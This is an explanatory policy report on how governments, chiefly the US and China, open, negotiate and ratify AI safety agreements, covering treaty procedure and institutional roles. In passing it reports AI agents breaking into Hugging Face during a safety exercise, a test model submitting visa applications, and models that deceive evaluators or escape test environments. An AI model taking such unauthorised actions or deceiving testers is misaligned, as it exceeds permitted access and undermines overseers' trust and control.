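# Which government actors must be engaged to launch intergovernmental AI safety agreements

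## What these agreements are and who can commit a state

An intergovernmental AI safety agreement is any commitment between governments, binding or not, that aims to reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some are short statements of principle that ministers endorse at a summit. Others are treaties, which create legal duties and may take states years to ratify. Since September 2026 the US administration has officially called the technology "super intelligence" (SI), so American texts often use that term.

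Every such agreement starts when someone in authority decides to open talks, and that person holds a different office in each country. Under international law, only a few office-holders can commit their state to the result. The legal form that governments choose mostly determines how many other people must agree, or at least not object.

### Four forms of agreement

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for treaties, the strongest form of agreement. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A companion convention of 1986 covers treaties with international organisations. Parties must perform a treaty in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty in this sense.

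A political declaration, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, is a text that governments endorse without taking on legal obligations. A government that later ignores it may damage its reputation with the others, but they have no legal claim against it.

Memoranda of understanding, which ministries and agencies use for practical cooperation, are harder to classify because the title does not settle whether the text is binding. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* has entries for memoranda, declarations and exchanges of notes alongside conventions and protocols. Legal status depends on whether the participants intended to bind themselves in law, and the International Law Commission, a UN expert body, is now writing guidance on how to determine this. Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, presented the first results in June in *Non-Legally Binding International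 Agreements*. Under the committee's provisional wording, a sentence in the text denying it legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that it is non-binding, though other clauses can contradict that sentence, for example by providing for the settlement of disputes. Where no such sentence exists, lawyers have to weigh several elements together, including the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct. The committee has left the list of indicators to a future session. Fife pointed to a maritime dispute between Somalia and Kenya, in which the International Court of Justice held a memorandum of understanding to be a binding treaty.

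The same draft covers agreements by ministries, government agencies, cities and the units of federal states, some of which sign without authorisation from the central government. Two AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks) may therefore be able to conclude a non-binding memorandum without involving a president, if their countries' rules allow it.

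A UN General Assembly resolution is generally a recommendation to governments. The UN Charter gives the Assembly the power to "initiate studies and make recommendations". A government that votes for an AI resolution takes a public position but does not take on a legal duty. Member states have, however, agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

### From the first decision to implementation

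International law does not require the decision to open talks to take any particular form, so a president can make it in a phone call. The next step is usually a negotiating mandate, the formal decision that authorizes officials to negotiate and sets the topics and limits. Each state has its own procedure for issuing one. The limits matter during the talks because a delegate who hears a good proposal outside the mandate has to ask their government for a new mandate.

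Drafting follows, and much of the work goes into provisions that outsiders rarely read, such as the final clauses, which set out who may sign, how a state gives its consent and when the treaty takes effect. If the UN Secretary-General is to be the depositary (the official custodian of the treaty), the department that services the talks must first send those clauses to the UN's Treaty Section for comment, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012).

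After drafting a treaty, negotiators adopt the text, which settles its form and content. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, all the states that took part in the drafting must normally consent. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not yet commit any state to the treaty's substance.

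Signing a multilateral treaty usually does not bind a state to it. The United Nations handbook calls the usual kind of signature "simple signature", by which a state signals that it will take steps towards consenting later. Until the state ratifies the treaty, or makes clear that it will not, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Definitive signature, which expresses full consent immediately, is more common in treaties between two states. A bilateral AI treaty could therefore skip ratification if both governments wanted that and their constitutions permitted it.

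Ratification is the step by which a state confirms that it accepts a treaty it has signed. People also use the word for a parliament's vote to approve a treaty, but even after that vote the state remains outside the treaty until its government delivers the signed instrument of ratification to the depositary. There is generally no deadline for doing so. The United States, for example, signed the Vienna Convention on 24 April 1970, and President Nixon urged senators to approve it the following year, as the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971) records. The Senate has never consented, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. The United States still generally accepts the convention as a statement of customary international law, so its rules are a fair guide to what American officials can do.

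A treaty enters into force under the conditions it sets or, if it sets none, once every negotiating state has consented. Ministries and regulators then implement it. This often requires new legislation, and governments use the time between signature and ratification to get it passed.

### Full powers

Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can represent their state for every act in making a treaty without a document proving their authority. Everyone else needs full powers, a written authority from the state to perform a particular act, with a few narrow exceptions. An ambassador may adopt the text of a treaty between the home and host countries, and a delegate accredited by a state to a conference or an international organisation may adopt a text there. Neither exemption covers giving the state's consent. A person may also act without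 full powers if practice or circumstances show that the states concerned meant to dispense with them. This last exception is of little help at the UN, whose *Full Powers Guidelines* (2010) require full powers from everyone who signs, except holders of the three top offices or someone temporarily filling one of them.

Most of the people who handle AI policy are not on that list. A digital minister, a national security adviser or the director of an AI safety institute can negotiate a treaty and still be unable to sign it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in talks with China on AI incidents, would need a document from the president or the secretary of state authorizing him to sign.

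One of the three top office-holders must sign the instrument authorizing someone to sign a treaty, and an official seal does not replace that signature. The instrument must identify the treaty and name the person who will sign it, not just an office such as "the permanent representative". The United Nations handbook recommends naming at least two people in case one cannot attend. Credentials are a separate document that allows a delegate to take part in a conference and sign its closing record, but not the treaty itself.

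If someone signs without authority, Article 8 deprives the act of legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. The law is less clear when a foreign minister has authority under Article 7 but signs in breach of the national constitution. Article 46 lets a state contest its consent only if the breach was manifest and concerned a domestic rule of fundamental importance. *Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1996 journal article, lists how Articles 7 and 46 fit together among the basic questions left unanswered. Governments would be wise to ask early whether a counterpart's signature needs parliamentary backing.

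None of this applies to a non-binding text. Anyone whom the government is content to send can endorse a political declaration.

### Six roles

Six roles recur in these negotiations, though one person sometimes fills two of them. The leader decides whether talks open and settles questions that officials cannot. The envoy prepares a summit or conducts talks in the leader's name. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent said President Trump had directed the dialogue with China. Bessent also disclosed the proposal for an incident channel days before the two presidents met, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The lead ministry is responsible for the issue and drafts the government's position. It need not be the foreign ministry, which is one reason outsiders often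 write to the wrong department.

The technical body supplies evidence about what advanced models can do and which failures are serious. Its strength varies widely between countries. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. They add that China has no single specialised body with a comparable mandate and divides oversight among several ministries and agencies.

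Depending on the country and the form of agreement, a legislature, a court or the government's own lawyers may be able to block an agreement, and a legislature can do so by never holding a vote. The last actor is the secretariat, which hosts the talks and keeps the documents. For a declaration, this may be a team in the host government. A treaty also needs a depositary. According to the United Nations handbook, the Secretary-General's general policy is to accept that role for treaties of worldwide interest produced by the General Assembly or a UN-convened conference, and for certain regional treaties. A treaty negotiated by a handful of AI powers would more likely be deposited with the state that hosted the conference.

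### One promise in two legal forms

Governments that want to promise one another prompt warning of serious AI incidents must first decide which incidents count. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that such unauthorised access would probably trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, and said that any incident involving nuclear command systems should reach national leaders quickly.

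Governments can put the promise into a declaration or a treaty, and the work for each role changes accordingly.

| Role | Political declaration | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Opens talks; endorses the text or sends a minister | Also signs or issues full powers, and later signs the ratification or leaves it to the foreign minister |
| Envoy | Sounds out other capitals and settles the wording | Also recruits enough states for entry into force; needs full powers to sign |
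| Lead ministry | Drafts a short text and names a contact point | Obtains a mandate; negotiates definitions, deadlines and final clauses |
| Technical body | Useful, but the text can go ahead without it | Helps to define a reportable incident before adoption; assesses cases afterwards |
| Legal or parliamentary body | Lawyers check that the text is non-binding | Approves the treaty where the constitution requires it; passes implementing law |
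| Secretariat | Host government's summit team | Depositary checks full powers and receives ratifications; may also relay alerts |

The declaration is much quicker. Leaders could agree that their governments will "inform one another without delay", add a sentence that the text creates no legal obligations, and publish it the same afternoon. They could leave the threshold vague. Washington and Beijing announced a channel in September 2026 but had not publicly agreed even this much. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement. By 17 November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

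But a government can only share information about incidents it knows of. Triolo told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would each need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Lee and Hedlin write that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to require this have stalled in Congress. An American president could thus endorse the declaration without asking Congress, but would have incidents to report only if Congress required companies to disclose them or companies did so voluntarily.

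With a treaty, this gap becomes a legal problem. A state that failed to give warning could not argue that its companies had no duty to report, since Article 27 rules out domestic law as a justification. Careful governments would therefore want the reporting law in place before they ratified, which involves the legislature much earlier. Where the constitution also requires the legislature to approve the treaty, it would have two chances to refuse. The technical body also gains influence, because lawyers now need a definition of "serious incident" that they can apply quickly to a real event.

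To save time, states can agree under Article 25 to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. A warning system could then start while parliaments were still debating, as far as existing domestic powers allowed. Governments could also put the basic duty to notify in the treaty and leave the exact threshold to a non-binding understanding that technical officials revise as models change. The understanding could still help to interpret the treaty, since members of Fife's committee noted that an agreement need not be binding to count for that purpose.

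## The United States: the White House, the departments and Congress

The president decides whether the United States opens talks on an AI agreement. The Constitution gives him the power to make treaties, and in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) the Supreme Court held that neither the Senate nor Congress as a whole can intrude on the negotiation. Several departments have legal duties before and after the talks. As of December 2026, however, a small group around President Trump has more influence over AI policy than most of those departments, and some of its members hold jobs that have little to do with diplomacy.

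Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, belongs to that group. She cannot legally commit the country to anything, but she has influence because she manages what reaches the president. The government's main AI body reports to both her and the president.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced this body, the Super Intelligence Force, in a Truth Social post on 4 October 2026. Newspapers have since printed different lists of its members, but Trump named its four leaders in the post, which Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes. They are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office.

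The wider membership is less certain. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* cites a Wall Street Journal report on the Force's charter that also names Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles as members. The report lists investor David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

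Clayton took office as intelligence director on 3 August 2026. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes his earlier career in corporate law and financial regulation. He told the Wall Street Journal that the risk of not being first in AI is high, and that he expects safety mechanisms to develop in dialogue with the industry. If someone proposes limits on American developers, he will probably ask first what China would do.

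The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its report to Trump and Wiles is due 120 days later, on 12 February 2027, though the charter allows an extension. The report will cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force also commissioned a risk study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Clayton said that Sacks, who co-chairs the council, would lead the study.

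CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees. Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure, Ferguson the one on law enforcement, and Michael the one on reporting and response. Michael's committee matters most for an agreement with other governments because it is to design the procedures for companies to warn the federal government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The charter reportedly also proposes examining whether to legally require companies to give these warnings.

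For now, the Super Intelligence Force relies on pressuring companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that its leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Participants in the October meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

Trump's post also put the Force in charge of the government's engagement with "Consumers, Public Interest Groups, Religious Organizations", infrastructure providers and AI companies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) opens with this outreach. The White House account of the first meeting, quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, promises contact with consumer protection groups and civil liberties advocates but does not list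 religious organizations. A church or an AI safety group can cite the president's words when it asks for a meeting, but neither the post nor the White House account entitles it to one. The tasks announced so far are domestic. The Force can shape the American position on an international agreement, but Trump has not asked it to negotiate one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days before he announced the Force, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The accord is a pledge by companies to one government, not an intergovernmental agreement. The signatories promised to have independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, and to keep their models from hacking outside systems. Signing was voluntary and the text appears to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's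 *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross lead the working group on carrying out the Accord. On 3 December, members of the Force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and set the first deadlines, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have a committee of independent directors review its compliance.

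Foreign governments have reason to watch those dates. Audits under the Accord could partly make up for the lack of a federal reporting law if the companies let the government see the results and pass them on, but the reported commitments don't require the companies to allow either.

### What each department can do

The State Department has the strongest legal position. Under its Circular 175 procedure, the American form of a negotiating mandate, an agency needs authorization from the secretary of state or a delegate before it negotiates or concludes a binding agreement. State's lawyers also judge whether a text is binding. The department has had less influence on AI than one would expect from these powers. Trump gave the talks with Beijing to Treasury Secretary Bessent, and the secretary of state is not one of the Force's four leaders.

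The National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947 to advise the president, cannot commit the country to an agreement. Its staff try to get the departments to agree on a position before the president decides. In May 2025 Trump made Secretary of State Marco Rubio acting national security adviser as well, which put him in charge of both this work and the treaty process. A year later, the White House sent *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump's directive on AI in national security, to fifteen officials, who did not include the secretary of commerce.

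The Commerce Department has two offices that an AI agreement might need. The Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of advanced chips, so any deal on computing power would involve it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models with the companies' consent. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department renamed it and told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. A foreign institute can still propose joint testing to CAISI, but CAISI is unlikely to argue for new international rules.

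Part of the technical work now falls to the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), led to a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to new models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the three agencies are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which systems count as frontier models. The order mainly concerns cyber defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists protecting national security systems and the Pentagon's networks among the tasks due by 2 July. If Washington ever agrees to exchange technical findings with other governments, much of what it knows may therefore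 be classified.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president but has no authority over other agencies. Its director, Michael Kratsios, has more influence than the office itself. He speaks for the administration on AI at the United Nations and, according to the American Institute of Physics, co-chairs the president's science council with Sacks.

The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would have to carry out any limit on military AI. Michael also gives the Pentagon a leading place in the Super Intelligence Force. The Justice Department set up its own task force on 13 October and announced it on 5 November. This task force coordinates prosecutions and is the department's main contact with the Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also advises on legislation, with instructions to favour proposals that avoid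 burdensome regulation.

### The objection to global governance

The administration has consistently opposed international control of AI. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally, and he repeated the point at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. On 23 September 2026 he told the Security Council that governments should avoid creating new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. In the same speech he pointed to American work on testing models and coordinating cyber defence.

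The administration has also shown some openness to international cooperation. On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of an AI verification system. On 25 September 2026, two days after Kratsios's latest speech, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents.

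The two positions can be reconciled. The administration objects to institutions that could tell American companies what to do. It has been more willing to discuss specific dangers with individual governments, and it has kept control of those talks. A proposal that two governments warn each other of accidents is therefore consistent with stated policy, unlike a proposal for a world AI agency.

Trump argues that domestic regulation would hold the United States back in its competition with China. That argument is weaker against a limit that China also accepts, provided each side can check the other's compliance. Advocates of an agreement could reasonably make this point to Clayton or Bessent, though there is little sign so far that either accepts it.

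### Three legal routes

American law recognizes three ways to conclude a binding international agreement. The most demanding is a treaty in the constitutional sense, which is narrower than the sense used in international law. The president submits the text to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations considers it first and can leave it without action for years. Two thirds of the senators present must then approve it, so if all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. The Senate may attach conditions to its approval, and the president still decides afterward whether to ratify.

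Votes on arms control treaties show how hard it is to reach the Senate's two-thirds threshold. The New START treaty with Russia passed in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty received only 48 votes in 1999, short of even a simple majority.

A congressional-executive agreement needs an ordinary law, which Congress can pass before or after the talks. Both houses vote by simple majority, but opponents in the Senate can usually require 60 votes to end debate. Trade agreements normally take this form, as did the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles. Another advantage for AI is that the same law could require companies to report incidents.

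The third route is a sole executive agreement, which the president concludes on his own constitutional authority, without a vote in Congress. The 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents took this form, and it is probably the closest precedent for a binding AI incident channel. A president acting alone cannot override a statute and would have difficulty imposing new duties on private developers.

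Congress has closed this third route for some purposes. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act bars the government from committing to limit American forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" except through a treaty or further legislation. That rule might well cover a binding cap on autonomous weapons, though almost certainly not a duty to report incidents. The president's lawyers would have to decide whether it covered a cap before the talks went far.

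A political declaration or other non-binding text avoids all three procedures, but the State Department may still have to report it to Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the secretary of state to send Congress the executive agreements the government concludes. Since an amendment took effect in September 2023, the department must also report a non-binding text if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either house's foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. Every month, the department sends the texts to the leaders of both houses and to the two committees, with an explanation of the legal authority for each.

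The reporting duty has a large exception for non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. If Bessent concluded an understanding on AI incidents at the Treasury, it would probably have to go to Congress within weeks. If Clayton or Michael concluded much the same text under their own departments' authorities, the duty would not apply. Outsiders tracking what Washington has promised can check which department signed to judge whether an agreement had to be reported.

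### What Congress can start or stop

Congress cannot appoint negotiators or order the president to open talks, but it can make the executive branch prepare for them. The defence act for 2026 created an AI Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* lists its tasks, which include studying how people could override AI systems through technical or operational controls, and analysing adversaries' use of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The committee must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary of defense must report by 31 January 2027. Congress passes a defence act almost every year, so the act is a realistic place to ask for a study of verification or incident reporting.

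Congress's power to stop talks comes mainly from its control of spending. Since 2011, a clause in annual spending laws, the Wolf Amendment, has barred the White House science office from using its funds for bilateral work with China unless Congress authorizes it or the office meets certain conditions. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that the science office had broken this rule by spending about $3,500 on a dialogue with Chinese officials. The Justice Department disagreed, holding that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. The two never settled the dispute, which gives Kratsios a reason for caution that Bessent does not have.

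Committees can also delay an agreement without a vote. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee controls treaties, and the Senate Commerce and House Science committees oversee CAISI. The Armed Services committees write the defence act, and the Appropriations committees decide what these offices may spend.

As of December 2026, the midterm elections of 3 November had not yet changed any of these committees, and the outgoing chairs keep their posts until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The majority party in each house then takes all of that house's committee chairs. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on Foreign Relations, did not stand for re-election, so someone else will take that position in any case. AI bills that have not passed by 3 January lapse and need new sponsors, but a treaty stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next. Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since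 the 1960s, so a treaty will need support from both.

Some House Democrats have said they want more than the Force offers. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorization, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections. They are natural contacts for anyone seeking a reporting law, but House members do not vote on treaties.

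### Writing to offices that no longer use the term "AI"

MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump argued for renaming AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Under the order, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the older terms "in any applicable setting". Existing regulations and contracts keep their wording.

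The order changes the name but not what it covers. For now, SI has the same broad definition as artificial intelligence in a federal statute, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president a proposal for a new statutory definition, which only Congress can enact.

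The order binds federal agencies, so a private group can write "AI" without breaking any rule, though it may lose goodwill. In October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY!", and on 28 November he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. In a letter to the Force or a department, it is safe to write "super intelligence (SI)" at first mention and cite the statutory definition, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Congressional offices work with statutes that still use "artificial intelligence", so the old term is fine there.

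The larger danger is misunderstanding, because researchers and campaigners have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Some want governments to prohibit these systems, but under the order's definition, a request to ban super intelligence would cover spam filters. Anyone who means the hypothetical systems has to describe them, for example by the tasks they could perform or the computing power used to train them.

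## China: Party leadership, ministries and affiliated institutes

In China, the Communist Party decides whether the state will negotiate an AI agreement and what it may concede. The government carries out the decision, and the Foreign Ministry usually presents it abroad. Xi Jinping is general secretary of the Party, president of the state and chairman of the Central Military Commission, so the Party, the state and the military all answer to him. Chinese diplomats who are persuaded by a foreign proposal can pass it upwards but can rarely change China's position.

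### How a position takes shape

The Party makes much of its policy through commissions, which are committees of senior leaders whose permanent offices coordinate the ministries. Xi chairs the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Under a 2023 law, the Party's central body for foreign affairs decides and coordinates foreign policy. Xi also chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which covers the internet and much of AI regulation. The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, oversees research policy.

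Wang Yi connects the Party leadership to the diplomats. He is a Politburo member and directs the Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026). He is also foreign minister, so he prepares options for the leadership and then instructs the ministry that presents its decisions.

A 1990 law on treaty procedure sets out how China authorizes negotiations. The Foreign Ministry, alone or with another ministry, recommends talks and submits a draft text in Chinese to the State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, which then decides. A ministry may conclude an agreement within its own remit in its own name, but it must go to the State Council if the subject is important or touches another ministry's work. An AI safety agreement would probably meet both conditions. On a subject this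 sensitive, ministers would almost certainly seek the Party leadership's approval first.

Chinese officials stay close to approved wording. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026) reports that Wang used nearly the same words at a forum in Xiong'an in October 2026. Xi repeated them to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times (2026). A proposal that builds on this wording is easier for Chinese officials to discuss, because they don't need permission to agree with that part.

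### What each ministry can do

The Foreign Ministry negotiates and speaks for China, but has no authority over AI developers. Its department for North America and Oceania handles talks with the United States, while its arms control department deals with military AI. In its public AI diplomacy, the ministry focuses much more on capacity-building (helping developing countries build and use AI) than on catastrophic risk.

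The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, writes ethics rules for scientists and houses the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Its officials can talk to foreign scientists about technical risks more easily than most diplomats can. The ministry lost several functions in a 2023 reorganisation and does not license AI products.

The Cyberspace Administration has the most direct power over companies. It shares its staff with the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, so it is both a Party office and a state regulator. It issued the 2023 interim rules on generative AI with six other agencies. According to technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Some services need a security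 assessment and an official filing before launch, and regulators may inspect training data and algorithms.

This leaves a gap that matters for an agreement, because the interim rules do not apply when a company trains a powerful model and uses it internally without offering it to the public. They also do not give independent evaluators continuing access to a laboratory during development. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, which it sorts into four grades. The United States has no equivalent duty at federal level. Operators would probably have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not a model that deceived its testers without damaging a network.

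The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the electronics and telecoms industries and for many technical standards. It supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body that tests AI models. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed the minister, Li Lecheng, on 6 November 2026, but does not name a successor. Anyone writing to the minister will need to check who has taken over.

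The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and helps decide where large data centres go. It would have little to do with an incident hotline, but a limit on computing power would be very hard to agree on without it.

The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, not the State Council. The Defence Ministry mostly handles relations with foreign militaries and does not command troops, so a promise from its officials about autonomous weapons would need backing from the commission and, in practice, from Xi. Xi himself affirmed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

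### Who went to which talks

China has sent a different institution to almost every important AI meeting.

| Occasion | Who led for China | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Talks with the United States in Geneva, May 2024 | Yang Tao, head of the North America and Oceania department | Foreign Ministry |
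| Paris summit, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice-premier, as Xi's special representative | State Council |
| Signing of the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement, July 2026 | Wang Yi, foreign minister | Foreign Ministry |
| Talks with the United States in New York, September 2026 | He Lifeng, vice-premier | State Council |

Wu appeared on stage at Bletchley with the US commerce secretary (Henshall, 2023, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). Bessent and He discussed AI during trade talks (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*).

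China seems to choose its representative to match the other side. It sent a science official to Britain's summit on the science of AI risk. The Foreign Ministry represented it in Geneva, where the United States sent diplomats and National Security Council staff. When Trump gave the subject to his treasury secretary, China chose the vice-premier who handles trade. No ministry has kept responsibility for the subject from one meeting to the next, which suggests that the leadership assigns it each time. The military led none of these delegations, although it may well have helped to prepare some of them.

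In autumn 2026, it was still unclear how Chinese ministries divided responsibility for AI talks with Washington. The Commerce Ministry, which has no large role in AI regulation, announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who spoke of an "intergovernmental dialogue" after the presidents met. Both ministries could be involved in the same process. Until Beijing names a lead, a proposal for those talks should go to both.

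### Which risks worry Beijing

Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social harms than about the risks that concern foreign advocates, who often assume Chinese leaders share their fears. These political and social harms include deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and unrest that threatens Party rule. Chinese companies have less computing power and believe that runaway self-improvement is technically a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree, which gives them little reason to accept a slowdown. Chan sees limited signs of change, especially on cybersecurity.

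Technical guidance has moved further. According to The Indian Express, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the national standards committee for cybersecurity, covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. Developers have no legal duty to follow it. The framework shows that Chinese technical officials accept these dangers as a subject for discussion, so a foreign counterpart can raise them without sounding eccentric, but it is weaker evidence of Xi's priorities. Beijing would probably be more receptive to a proposal about cyberattacks or loss of control over AI agents than to one that starts from human extinction.

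### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's nearest counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese institutions presented around the Paris summit in February 2025. In Chinese it is called a "research network", which is more accurate. Members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the industry ministry's research academy. The people behind it include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist.

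The association gives foreign AI safety institutes a point of contact, and several of its members evaluate models themselves. It can arrange joint research or send experts to a meeting, but it has no legal power to demand access to a company's model and cannot make commitments for the Chinese state. A foreign institute that wants a joint test could start with the association, but would also need a ministry if it wants the Chinese government to promise to share the results.

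### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing has put more diplomatic effort into a body of its own. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Li Qiang proposed what became the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. Gokce (2026) reported in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* that its founding agreement was signed on 16 July 2026. The agreement is a treaty that creates an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai.

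Wang Yi signed for China, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), a repost of the official account, lists other signatories with a range of posts, including the foreign ministers of Laos and Pakistan, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs and Maxim Oreshkin, a Kremlin deputy chief of staff. Unlike the foreign ministers, Oreshkin would normally have needed "full powers", a document authorizing him to sign. The list is a rough guide to who deals with AI in each government.

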